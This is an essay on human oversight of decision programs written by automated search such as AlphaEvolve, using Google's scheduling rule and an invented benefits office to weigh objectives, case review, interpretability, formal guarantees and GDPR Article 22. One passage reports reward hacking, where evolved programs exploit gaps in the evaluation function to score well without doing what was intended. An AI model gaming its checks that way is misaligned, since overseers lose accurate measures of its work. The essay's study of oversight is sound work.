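# Human oversight of decision programs written by automated search

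## How automated search writes a decision program and what people control

A decision program is executable code that takes facts about a case and returns a decision or a recommendation. Examples include the code a bank uses to clear card payments and the code a data centre uses to pick a machine for each incoming job. For most of the history of computing, people wrote such programs line by line. In automated search, a procedure generates many candidate programs, scores each one and builds new candidates from the best. Although nobody writes the final rule, people still choose the search's goal and the data it runs on, and they can read the resulting program, check individual decisions or restrict what the program may do. Human oversight here means using those powers to find bad decisions and change them. People disagree about which of the powers matter most.

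Suppose a benefits office needs a rule for deciding disputed claims. If officials write it, they start from the statute and from cases they remember. They might write that a late claim stands if the claimant was in hospital when the deadline passed, and a claimant who loses can ask for their reason. If the office uses automated search instead, an engineer writes code that compares candidate programs with past claims, and the search uses those comparisons to select a program. That program might multiply the days of delay by the number of earlier claims and refuse the claim whenever the product exceeds 37. No official chose that number, and the search kept the line because programs containing it matched more past outcomes than programs without it.

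People write bad rules, and a search may well find one that decides more claims correctly than the officials' rule does. But the office then loses the chain of reasons from the law to the line of code, and it has to replace that chain with something else.

How much human oversight a decision program needs depends on what happens to its output. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The same "refuse" output may appear as a suggestion on a caseworker's screen or trigger a letter that stops someone's payments.

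### The search, step by step

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a well-documented example. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues presented it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) as a coding agent for scientific and engineering problems. Google made it generally available as a cloud service in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

Before a run, people supply a problem statement, an initial program and an evaluation function (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*). The problem statement describes the goal in ordinary language and becomes part of the prompts for the language models that rewrite the program. The initial program is usually a naive solution. It has to run, but according to Novikov and colleagues, it can consist of one-line functions that return a constant. The evaluation function is the code that scores each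 candidate program, and AlphaEvolve cannot modify it. This code defines the objective for the search, so anything users want but leave out of it does not affect a program's score.

In the invented benefits office, the evaluation function might run a candidate program on 900 past claims and return the share of claims where its answer matches the final outcome on file. The initial program might refuse every claim.

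Users also add special comments to the code to mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may rewrite. Everything outside the markers stays as the users wrote it.

The cycle then begins by selecting a parent program. AlphaEvolve stores scored programs in a database and draws on them for the next round. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an interface for steering such searches, describes the selection common to these systems as a weighted lottery in which higher-scoring programs are more likely to be chosen, but the top program is not chosen every time. A population descended from one early success soon has little variety. Many systems therefore divide the population into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs.

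The search then creates a variant of the parent. In genetic programming, an older approach, researchers wrote a fixed set of operators to do this. A mutation changed a piece of a program at random, and a crossover combined pieces of two programs. Novikov and colleagues point out that such operators are hard to design and may miss what matters in a given field. In AlphaEvolve, a large language model makes the change. Its prompt contains the parent, some earlier programs with their scores, and the problem statement, and its reply gives the exact lines to replace and their replacements.

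In the invented benefits office, random mutation might turn "more than 14 days late" into "more than 41 days late", or into something that does not run. A language model might add a clause about hospital stays, with a comment on why the clause should help. Liang and colleagues call such edits deliberate and semantically meaningful, and these edits probably explain much of the gain in efficiency over random change. However, a clause tends to spread if it scores well and die out if it scores badly, whether its comment is sensible or misleading.

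The evaluation function then runs the new program and records its scores. To save computing time, AlphaEvolve can test a candidate on a few easy cases first and drop it if it fails. The system maximises every score it receives, so users have to submit quantities they want to reduce, such as delay, cost or wrongful refusals, with a minus sign. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the technical manual for the service, recommends using no more than three to five metrics, with scores that vary continuously, because a bare pass or fail gives the search too little information to make gradual improvements.

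People make these choices and sometimes get them wrong. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *ThetaEvolve*, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, that the evaluation function AlphaEvolve's developers provided for one mathematical problem contained several typos. The typos changed the problem, so a search using that function works on a different problem from the one intended.

After the new program is scored, it enters the database and the cycle repeats. Liang and colleagues say the search usually stops when it reaches a time limit, a target score or a maximum number of programs. Google Cloud sets default limits of 100 programs and 24 hours, and maximum limits of 100,000 programs and seven days.

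When the search uses a single score, the winner is the candidate *p* with the largest *h*(*p*), where *h* is the evaluation function and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the candidates that the run produced. The winner is only the best of those *n* programs by that one measure, on the data that the users chose. With several scores, there may be no single winner. One program in the invented office might wrongly refuse few claimants but pay many claims it should not, while another does the reverse. The programs that no other candidate beats on one score without doing worse on another form the Pareto frontier, and somebody has to choose one of them.

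After the search, a careful user tests the winning program on held-back data (cases the search never used) and then decides whether and how to deploy it.

The volume of output has grown quickly. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model. The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve evolved programs of up to hundreds of lines and could work with only thousands of samples. Bäuerle and colleagues write that by 2026 a run could last several days and generate many tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. They see limited value in showing all of these to a user. Reading 20,000 programs at ten minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, so in practice people look at scores, charts and summaries, and read a handful of candidates, if any.

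### A rule found by search and put to work

Google's scheduling rule for its data centres is the clearest case of a decision program that this process produced and that went into service. Borg, the software that manages Google's clusters of machines, assigns each incoming job to a machine. A bad assignment strands resources because the machine runs out of memory while much of its processor capacity is idle, or the reverse, and can take no more jobs.

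AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Borg already used and produced a replacement that fits in seven lines of code. For each machine, let *c* be the share of its free processor capacity that the job would take up, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's priority is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the scheduler prefers machines with a higher value. The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule penalises lopsided fits. The first two terms favour machines on which the job takes up little of the free space. Since *c* and *m* never exceed 1 for a machine that can run the job, the first two terms can never cost more than 2 points, whereas the penalty for a lopsided fit has no ceiling.

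For a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, a machine with 10 cores and 40 gigabytes free has *c* and *m* both equal to 0.2, and its priority is −2.4. A machine with 4 cores and 80 gigabytes free has a *c* of 0.5 and an *m* of 0.1, and its priority is −5.8. The rule therefore favours the first machine. On the second, the job would leave 72 gigabytes of memory free but only 2 cores, and few later jobs could use that much memory with so few cores.

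Novikov and colleagues report that the search scored rules using a simulator fed with historical snapshots of Google's workloads. The team then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that had not been used in the search, found that it beat the existing rule, and rolled it out to the whole fleet. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025 the rule had been in production for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). These are the company's own figures, and outsiders can't check them because they have no access to the fleet.

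Google's engineers preferred AlphaEvolve's rule to one from deep reinforcement learning, a method that trains a neural network by trial and error, partly because people can read the rule's code, debug it and predict what it will do. The worst the rule can do is waste capacity, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found to be available and able to run the job. Novikov and colleagues therefore call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction".

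Decisions about people seldom come with that protection. The invented benefits office could restrict its program to returning "pay" or "refuse", and only on claims where the law permits either. One of those answers would still be wrong for a given claimant, so the restriction would not prevent every harmful decision.

Later uses have stayed close to the engineering pattern. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, lists uses such as rules for what to keep in fast memory, rules for how a database compacts its files, and delivery routes for a logistics company. None of the listed uses is a program that rules on a person's claim. So the evidence that search can produce good decision programs comes from settings in which errors do little harm and are easy to measure. Liang and colleagues give two conditions for the method: people must be able to express a solution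 as an executable program, and a computer must be able to evaluate it automatically by a sufficiently reliable metric. A benefits rule easily meets the first condition, but it is much less clear whether past outcomes on file are a reliable metric of what claimants should have received.

### Where people can act

Suppose the invented benefits office runs a search that tries 20,000 programs on the 900 past claims and returns the one that scores best. In use, that program decides 90% of disputed claims correctly. With 500 disputed claims a month, it gets 50 wrong each month, or 600 a year. The office does not know the 90% figure, only the program's score on the 900 past claims, which may be higher. It also does not know which decisions are wrong, so it cannot correct them.

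There are eight points at which people could do something about those 50 decisions.

| Point of control | AlphaEvolve and Google's scheduler | Invented benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Users write the evaluation function, which the system cannot modify | Officials define a right answer and decide whether a wrongful refusal counts for more than a wrongful payment |
| Data | Engineers scored candidates on snapshots of past workloads | Officials choose the 900 claims and the facts that each file contains |
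| Search space | Markers show which blocks of code the system may rewrite | Officials keep fixed statutory rules outside those blocks |
| Budget | Google Cloud allows up to 100,000 programs or seven days | The office pays for 20,000 programs |
| Choice of winner | Users can sort the finished programs by any metric | A manager takes the top scorer, or a shorter program with a slightly lower score |
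| Case review | The scheduler assigns each job without a person's approval | A caseworker checks single decisions before or after they take effect |
| Deployment limits | The rule ranks only machines that can run the job | The program handles only small claims, or runs for a six-month trial |
| Stopping | Users can pause a run | A named official can end the search or withdraw the program |

A deployment limit restricts where, when, how far or how long a program may act. The power to withdraw a program already in use is one such limit. The table lists stopping separately because people can also halt the search, long before any program affects a claimant.

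The first five controls operate before the program decides a live case. Each involves a few choices that affect every later decision. If an official defines a right answer badly, that definition applies to all 500 claims a month. In case review, a caseworker who catches an error corrects only that claim. The early controls may therefore achieve more for the same effort, but they work through code and statistics, and officials who know benefits law may not be able to tell a good evaluation function from a bad one.

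Some of the controls in the table are less firm than they look. AlphaEvolve cannot rewrite the evaluation function, but a candidate program can exploit a gap in it to score high without doing what the people who wrote the function wanted. This failure, called reward hacking, was frequent when Bäuerle and colleagues gave the system to 11 mathematicians. The problem statement steers the search as well as describing the task. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work with AlphaEvolve in which the advice in the prompt significantly influenced the final result. Users can also overlook the language model setting. Google Cloud changes the default model as newer ones appear, so an office that leaves the setting blank and repeats its search a few months later may get its new program from a different model.

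### In, on and over the loop

Writers on automation describe a person's position relative to a loop, the repeated cycle in which a system takes in a case and acts on it. A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A person on the loop monitors the system as it runs and can intervene. A person over the loop sets the objectives and reviews the results but does not follow individual cases.

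In the invented benefits office, a caseworker who signs each of the 500 decisions is in the loop. A supervisor who watches the daily refusals and can pull a claim out of the queue is on the loop. A board that approves the evaluation function and reads a quarterly error report is over the loop. Even in an office with all three, the board may believe the caseworkers are catching the errors while the caseworkers assume the board has tested the program.

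Automated search gives people two cycles to oversee, one that produces programs and one in which the chosen program decides cases. Within the search, Bäuerle and colleagues distinguish an inner loop, in which the system generates and scores candidates, from an outer loop, in which people define the problem, interpret results and start again. In the existing systems that Liang and colleagues reviewed, the inner loop was fully automatic, and people had no good way to redirect a search during the run. Their own system lets an expert suggest a direction, merge two programs or ban a line of descent, with involvement ranging from passive monitoring to step-by-step control. A person can therefore closely control the search but have no part in the decisions that follow. In public offices, it is probably more common for a caseworker to sign decisions without having taken part in the search, and the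 caseworker may never have met the people who set it up.

Oversight can be nominal or meaningful in any of these positions. It is nominal when a person has a formal role but does not, or cannot, change bad outcomes. It is meaningful when people have the knowledge, authority, time and motive to change bad outcomes, and there is evidence that they do. The caseworker in the invented office, for example, might have two minutes for each claim and have to justify in writing every departure from the program, but not agreement with it. All 50 wrong decisions may well go uncorrected then, even though the caseworker is in the loop. The board can fail in the same way if it approves an evaluation function that none of its members can read.

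The requirement of evidence is the hardest part of the definition to meet. Job descriptions and procedures can establish authority and, with some effort, time, but they can't establish that wrong decisions turn into right ones. An evaluator (a person or body that judges whether oversight works) has to test for that. The evaluator also has to check whether changes were correct as well as count them, because a caseworker who overturns 50 correct decisions a month helps nobody.

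People who accept all of this still disagree about where humans should exercise control. Some would have people control the objective and the deployment limits, because a few choices there govern every decision the program makes. Others hold that people must understand the program before they let it decide anything, since a rule can score well on past cases for reasons that fail on new ones. Others want a person involved in every decision, because they believe a claimant has a right to the judgement of someone who can look at the individual case and change the result. Sceptics reply that reviewers often let a program's errors through, and that no office should count them as a safeguard until it has evidence that they correct wrong decisions.

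## The case for control through objectives and limits, and the case for understanding the program

People who favor human control through the objective, the data and the limits argue first that nobody can read every candidate program or check every decision the selected program makes.

Choosing an objective also involves a value judgment. In the invented benefits office, somebody has to decide how many wrongful payments to risk to prevent one wrongful refusal, and search cannot answer that. If officials count a wrongful refusal as three errors in the evaluation function, a minister, a court or a claimants' group can see the ratio and dispute it. Scoring only the share of correct answers gives the two errors equal weight, although nobody decided that they should have it.

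### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that people can have control in the moral sense without being close to a system in space or time. This answers the worry that someone who sets a goal and walks away no longer controls anything. The paper responds to the debate about autonomous weapons, in which scholars and policymakers broadly agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but engineers had no detailed theory of what the phrase required. Some critics wanted a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happened. The paper objects that a person can be present and do no more than press a button when a light comes on. It proposes two necessary conditions for control, called tracking and tracing.

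Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action only if the process behind it can respond to reasons. An agoraphobic person, for example, may see a strong reason to go into the street and help someone, but the phobia keeps them from acting on it.

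A system can give correct answers without tracking anything relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snowy backgrounds. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. In the invented benefits office, a program might likewise refuse the right claims among the 900 on file by refusing late claims from one district, which happened to be weak. It would track the officials' reasons only if its answer depended on the cause of the delay rather than the district.

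Tracing requires the system's behaviour to lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the office's engineer knows that the 900 claims include nobody without a fixed address, but thinks the consequences are the manager's business. The manager accepts responsibility but believes that the program works for everyone. Neither meets both requirements, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would call the result a responsibility gap.

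Neither condition requires anyone to approve individual decisions. The relevant reasons may belong to legislators or designers, and people can also improve tracking by changing the setting a system works in. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that cannot safely deal with cyclists but might stay under control if it had its own lane. The office could similarly send every claim that involves a hospital stay to a caseworker.

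Control in this sense does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may control it fully. By the same reasoning, officials who wrote an evaluation function to cut payments regardless of the law could be in full control of an unlawful program.

The best objection to the account is that tracking is hard to measure. An evaluator would need to know which reasons count, whose they are and how reliably the program must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the answers depend on the setting, which is sensible but leaves evaluators to work out most of them. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tried to resolve an ambiguity in the framework and make it easier to apply. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, tried to turn tracking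 into design requirements for cars that switch between human and automated driving, partly by using a concept of control from traffic psychology.

Their attempt is a reasonable reply to the objection that nobody could ever measure tracking, but an evaluator can't use requirements for cars to decide what to test in a benefits rule. The evaluator could partly test such a rule by taking 200 past files, changing one fact in each and checking whether the decision changes when it should. That would catch a program that uses the claimant's district in place of the reason for delay, but only if somebody had thought of changing the district.

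### Guaranteed safe AI

A more demanding version of the same view replaces sample cases with proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical system, because testers may miss a serious failure. They propose that such a system should come with a quantitative guarantee, built from three components:

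- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc tests are at level 1 and standardised tests at level 2. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the space of possible situations it has not yet covered. Testing a winning program on held-back claims would probably rank at level 1 or 2.

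The proposal suits automated search because it applies however the system was produced and whether or not anyone can interpret it. With a formal proof, people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of handwritten code. The search could then return a 5,000-line program that nobody has read, and the office could still know that the program never breaks a stated rule.

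Some rules are easy to state in this way. The invented office could require that the program never refuse a claim for lateness if the claimant was in hospital on the day of the deadline. This rule concerns only the facts in the file and the program's answer, so a verifier could in principle check it for every possible file without a model of the outside world. A rule that no refusal may leave a claimant unable to pay the rent is harder, because to check it the office would need a model of claimants' savings, their landlords and the time an appeal takes.

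Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex for such models. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a probability of at most *q* of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets the specification over *n* steps should meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

With a 1% chance of error each month, the chance of no error is about 89% over one year and 55% over five. The office could strengthen the guarantee by authorising the program for a year at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such time limits, along with monitoring for signs that the world model has gone wrong. They also suggest that a world model can allow for a set of possible human behaviours without predicting which one will occur.

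Another of their replies is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is persuasive, and probably the proposal's main attraction for a public body, since outsiders can challenge a written assumption. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. That argument helps little here, because a benefits rule can harm people without containing any model of their lives.

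The proposal is still largely a research programme. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that strong guarantees take a great deal of work to obtain even for relatively simple properties of software, though they expect AI to automate much of it. A proof also does not correct a bad specification. If officials forget to mention prisoners in the specification, the verifier will certify a program that refuses all of them for lateness.

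### Why some people want to read the program

The opposing view starts from that last problem. Evaluation functions and specifications cover only what their writers thought of. Someone who reads the program may notice a fault that nobody thought to look for.

In the invented office, one line of the program multiplies days of delay by earlier claims and refuses anything above 37. An official who read that line would probably see the fault in a few minutes. A chronically ill person with 38 earlier claims loses a payment for being one day late, while a first-time claimant can be a year late without triggering the rule, because the product is zero. If the 900 past claims include few people of either kind, the fault hardly affects the program's score.

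In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) made an influential case for interpretable models, whose calculations people can follow, over black boxes that come with an explanation. The explanation is usually a second model that imitates the black box. Rudin argues that this second model cannot be right everywhere, because a perfect imitation could replace the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and the user does not know which.

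An imitation can also give the same answers as the original for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS that included race and concluded that the tool depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other facts correlated with race. If the company had published the model, people could have checked whether it used race.

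This criticism can also apply to programs from automated search, even though they are code that anyone with access can open. Rudin counts any function too complicated for a person to comprehend as a black box, and a program of several thousand lines may well be one. A comment that a language model writes beside a line of code has the same weakness as the explanations she criticizes, because it may describe the line correctly but has no effect on what the line does.

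Rudin also compares COMPAS with a rule list that the CORELS algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the two models have similar error rates, although COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors. Having so many inputs also makes data-entry errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

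This comparison supports Rudin's argument less than it first appears to. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and she says it would be interpretable if the company published it. The result therefore shows that secrecy brought no gain in accuracy in one county, but it is weaker evidence about complexity. The rule list does show why readability is useful, because anyone can see that it treats young men differently from young women and can object.

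### The set of near-equally good programs

Rudin's more general argument is that a readable program often costs little accuracy because many different programs are almost equally good. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set of near-equally good models precisely. In the terms used here, it is

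*R*(*ε*) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *ε* }

*F* is the collection of programs under consideration, and *L*(*f*) is the loss of program *f*, such as the share of past claims it gets wrong. The program with the smallest loss is *f*\*, and *ε* is the extra loss that people will accept. Suppose the best program in the invented office gets 837 of the 900 past claims right. With an *ε* of one percentage point, the set contains every program that gets at least 828 right. A difference of nine claims could easily be due to chance in which 900 claims the office had on file.

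The set may contain a readable program. Suppose that every complicated program has a simple one that disagrees with it on at most 1% of claims. The simple program's error rate is then at most one percentage point higher, so if the complicated program's loss is at least one point below the threshold, the simple program is also in the set. A larger set has room for more complicated programs whose 1% neighbourhoods don't overlap, and therefore contains more simple programs that differ from one another.

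Much of the case for understanding the program depends on the assumption that a simple program can come close to a complex one. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, defend this assumption for data in tables, where small decision trees can often approximate large ones. They tested seven types of model on credit records from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. Accuracy on test data ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%, and people could interpret the most accurate model. A decision tree with seven end points, which an algorithm found in 8.1 seconds, reached about 72%, as good as the neural network. The models also relied on different facts. For example, revolving debt had a large effect on one model's predictions but hardly any on another's.

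Noise helps explain why such sets can be large. When outcomes are partly random, no program can predict all of them, and a complicated program will fit random variation in the data. People then have to restrict the search to simpler programs, and *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) presents evidence from 19 datasets that a larger fraction of simple models then comes close to the best. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) restates the argument and concludes that a large set suppresses the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Disputed benefit claims probably contain a lot of noise, since two caseworkers may decide similar files differently.

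The argument fails where the set is small or contains no simple program. If a task has little noise and demands an exact answer, a program that is nearly right may be useless. Simple rules also approximate good programs poorly when the input is a photograph or a claimant's handwritten letter. Rudin describes neural networks that classify birds by comparing parts of a picture with typical examples, at roughly the accuracy of ordinary networks, but few people would call such a network as readable as a seven-line rule. Even if a readable program exists, the search may miss it, because finding the best short rule list or tree is computationally hard in general.

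The published results also concern trees, scoring systems and similar models, so they may not apply to the free-form code that AlphaEvolve writes. Google's seven-line scheduling rule is encouraging, but it is only one case.

A more basic limit is that the set depends on the loss. If the past decisions were wrong about people in prison, programs that repeat the mistake score well, whether or not they are readable. Programs in the set can also treat individuals very differently. Two programs that each decide 450 of 500 claims correctly may disagree on as many as 100 of them. Because they score the same, choosing between them is a value choice.

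### Accuracy and false confidence

Critics of the demand for readable programs say that it reduces accuracy. In the invented office, one percentage point of accuracy means five more correct decisions a month, or 60 a year, and each of those claimants might prefer an unreadable program that got their case right. Rudin's best reply is that comparisons on a fixed dataset leave out what people learn by reading the model. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a given dataset. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and processing it again. She concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time, but argues that a flawed model costs more when the stakes are high.

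For the office, a readable program that makes five extra errors a month is worth using only if officials who read it find and fix faults that cause more than five errors a month.

People who read a program might find nothing wrong with it and trust it more for having read it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites several studies in which people often accepted incorrect AI recommendations, and in which explanations did not reliably align their trust with the system's reliability. Rudin can answer that she opposes explanations, but that defends her proposal only against evidence about explanations. Only experiments on comprehension can establish whether people who read a short program judge it well.

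The two views can be combined, because people can include readability in the objective. CORELS minimises the share of wrong answers plus a penalty *λ* for each rule in the list. If the invented office set *λ* at 0.01, the search would add a rule only if the rule corrected at least nine more of the 900 claims. Officials could then read the resulting short program and use what they learned to rewrite the evaluation function. They would still have to decide what to do when the best readable program is clearly worse than the best unreadable one.

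### What would settle the disagreement

Part of the disagreement is about values. Some people think someone whose claim is refused is owed a rule they can read, even if an unreadable one would lead to fewer mistakes, and no experiment will change their minds. The rest is about facts that people could find out.

The case for control through objectives depends on evaluation functions capturing nearly everything that matters. Reward hacking is frequent enough to give some reason to doubt that they do. An office could test this by asking people who had no part in writing the function to invent difficult cases, then running the winning program on those cases and counting the serious faults that its score had not revealed. If such faults were rare across many searches, there would be much less need to read the programs.

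An office could also measure, one task at a time, how much accuracy it loses by requiring readable programs. It could run a restricted search for short programs beside the unrestricted one and compare the best program from each on held-out data. As an easier first step, Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods. In their view, a search for a readable model is probably worth the effort if those methods score alike without overfitting. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Such reports would show how often her argument holds outside the datasets her group chose.

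Testing whether readers find faults requires seeded errors, which are mistakes deliberately planted in a program. Some officials would get the program's code, while others would get only its scores and a tool for trying out cases. If both groups found the same number of faults, reading the code would add little.

The case for proof also depends on people being able to check a world model more easily than a program. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays chess well, so the world may sometimes be easier to describe than good behaviour in it. They say it is an empirical question whether this holds in a given domain. For benefit claims, either could be easier to describe, since the statute may be shorter than the program, but the effects of a refusal on a household are much harder to write down. An evaluator could test this by planting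 mistakes in both the world model and the program and comparing how well experts in benefits law find them in each.

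## The case for a person in every decision, and the case against relying on reviewers

Some people hold that a person should make any decision that seriously affects someone, or at least be able to decide the case again. That person can hear facts the program has no input for, give the claimant reasons and answer for the result. On this view, a claimant could justifiably complain that nobody had listened to them, even if the benefits program that decided their claim had a sound objective and seven readable lines.

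Suppose the law in the invented benefits office excuses lateness for good cause, and a woman filed her claim 20 days late because her landlord had withheld her post. The program receives the number of days late, the number of earlier claims and a code for hospital stays. It has no field for landlords, and adding one would do little for the next claimant, whose reason will be different. A caseworker can ask the woman what happened, decide whether to believe her and judge whether her reason is good cause.

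*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) sets out much of the case for a person in every decision before criticizing the policies that rest on it. Judges, teachers, social workers and caseworkers apply public policy to individuals. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats and saw a paradox in their work, because they have to follow rules to treat everyone alike but also respond to each person's circumstances. Policies often have vague or conflicting goals, so someone has to work out what they require in cases the drafters did not foresee, and a program can only apply the rule it already has.

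Discretion has drawbacks too, because it makes claimants depend on the judgement and morals of whichever official gets the file. Many people want rules precisely because they distrust that discretion. Green also accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but still thinks individual justice requires human judgement where a decision depends on ethics and context.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

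The EU wrote a version of this view into its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

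The obvious way around the article is to have a program produce a score and leave the final decision to someone else. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and would not list the factors or their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

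The Court split Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA calculated that probability automatically, which satisfied the second condition. For the third, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A credit agency that produces a score therefore makes an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on that score.

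The judges also had a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get the explanation she had a right to, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score and banks generally do not have that information.

The Court also treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so a public office can breach it even if nobody complains. A national law that authorises automated decisions must itself provide for human intervention and a chance to challenge the result. A benefits office would more naturally rely on such a law than on a contract or consent.

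The invented office therefore could not safely assume that calling the program's output a recommendation takes it outside Article 22. But the ruling concerned an agency and a bank, and the judges stressed that three parties were involved, so a court might treat a program and a caseworker in the same office differently. The Court also set no threshold for "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a finding of fact about the banks' behaviour. By that reasoning, the same program's output could be a decision in an office that always follows it and advice in an office that does not. The rate of agreement alone is a poor measure of whether reviewers are simply following the program, since a perfect reviewer would agree 99% of the time with a program that was right 99% of the time.

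The law may change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, sees the European Commission's proposed amendments as a move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions. A draft of the member states' first compromise text dropped the plan to weaken Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the digital rights network EDRi. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has its own position.

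### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does, fourteen require human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. He is therefore criticising case review, and does not object to human control in general.

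He first argues that people cannot do what these policies require of them. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding someone who signs every decision. A right to human intervention afterwards helps only people who ask for it, and many lack the means or knowledge to do so. Suppose 40 of the invented office's 50 wrong decisions each month are wrongful refusals, and one in four of those claimants asks for a review. Even a reviewer who never made a mistake would correct only ten of the 40.

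Green argues that policies requiring discretion or meaningful input do little better. He cites research in which people, including experts, followed bad advice from algorithms and overrode good advice. None of the policies defines meaningful oversight precisely, but he finds three components in them: reviewers can overrule the system, they understand it, and they weigh all the relevant information without relying on its answer. Judges can already overrule these systems, and he argues that this has not improved outcomes. He considers the other two components either unhelpful in the forms policymakers propose or extremely hard to achieve.

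In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described another, structural problem with relying on reviewers as one of the "ironies of automation". An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than people, and then asks the same people to check the machine. Suppose a caseworker in the invented office would decide 80% of disputed claims correctly without help, while the program gets 90% right. If the caseworker overrules the program whenever they disagree, every final decision is the caseworker's, and the office makes 100 mistakes a month instead of the 50 the program would make alone.

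The caseworker can do better than that only by knowing something useful about the disagreements, such as a fact the program never received or a type of claim on which it often fails. Supporters of a person in every decision have in mind the claimant whose landlord kept her post, but Green is concerned about a reviewer who sees the program's answer and has no reliable way to tell when it is wrong. He doubts that the extra facts solve this problem, because studies suggest that people give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises.

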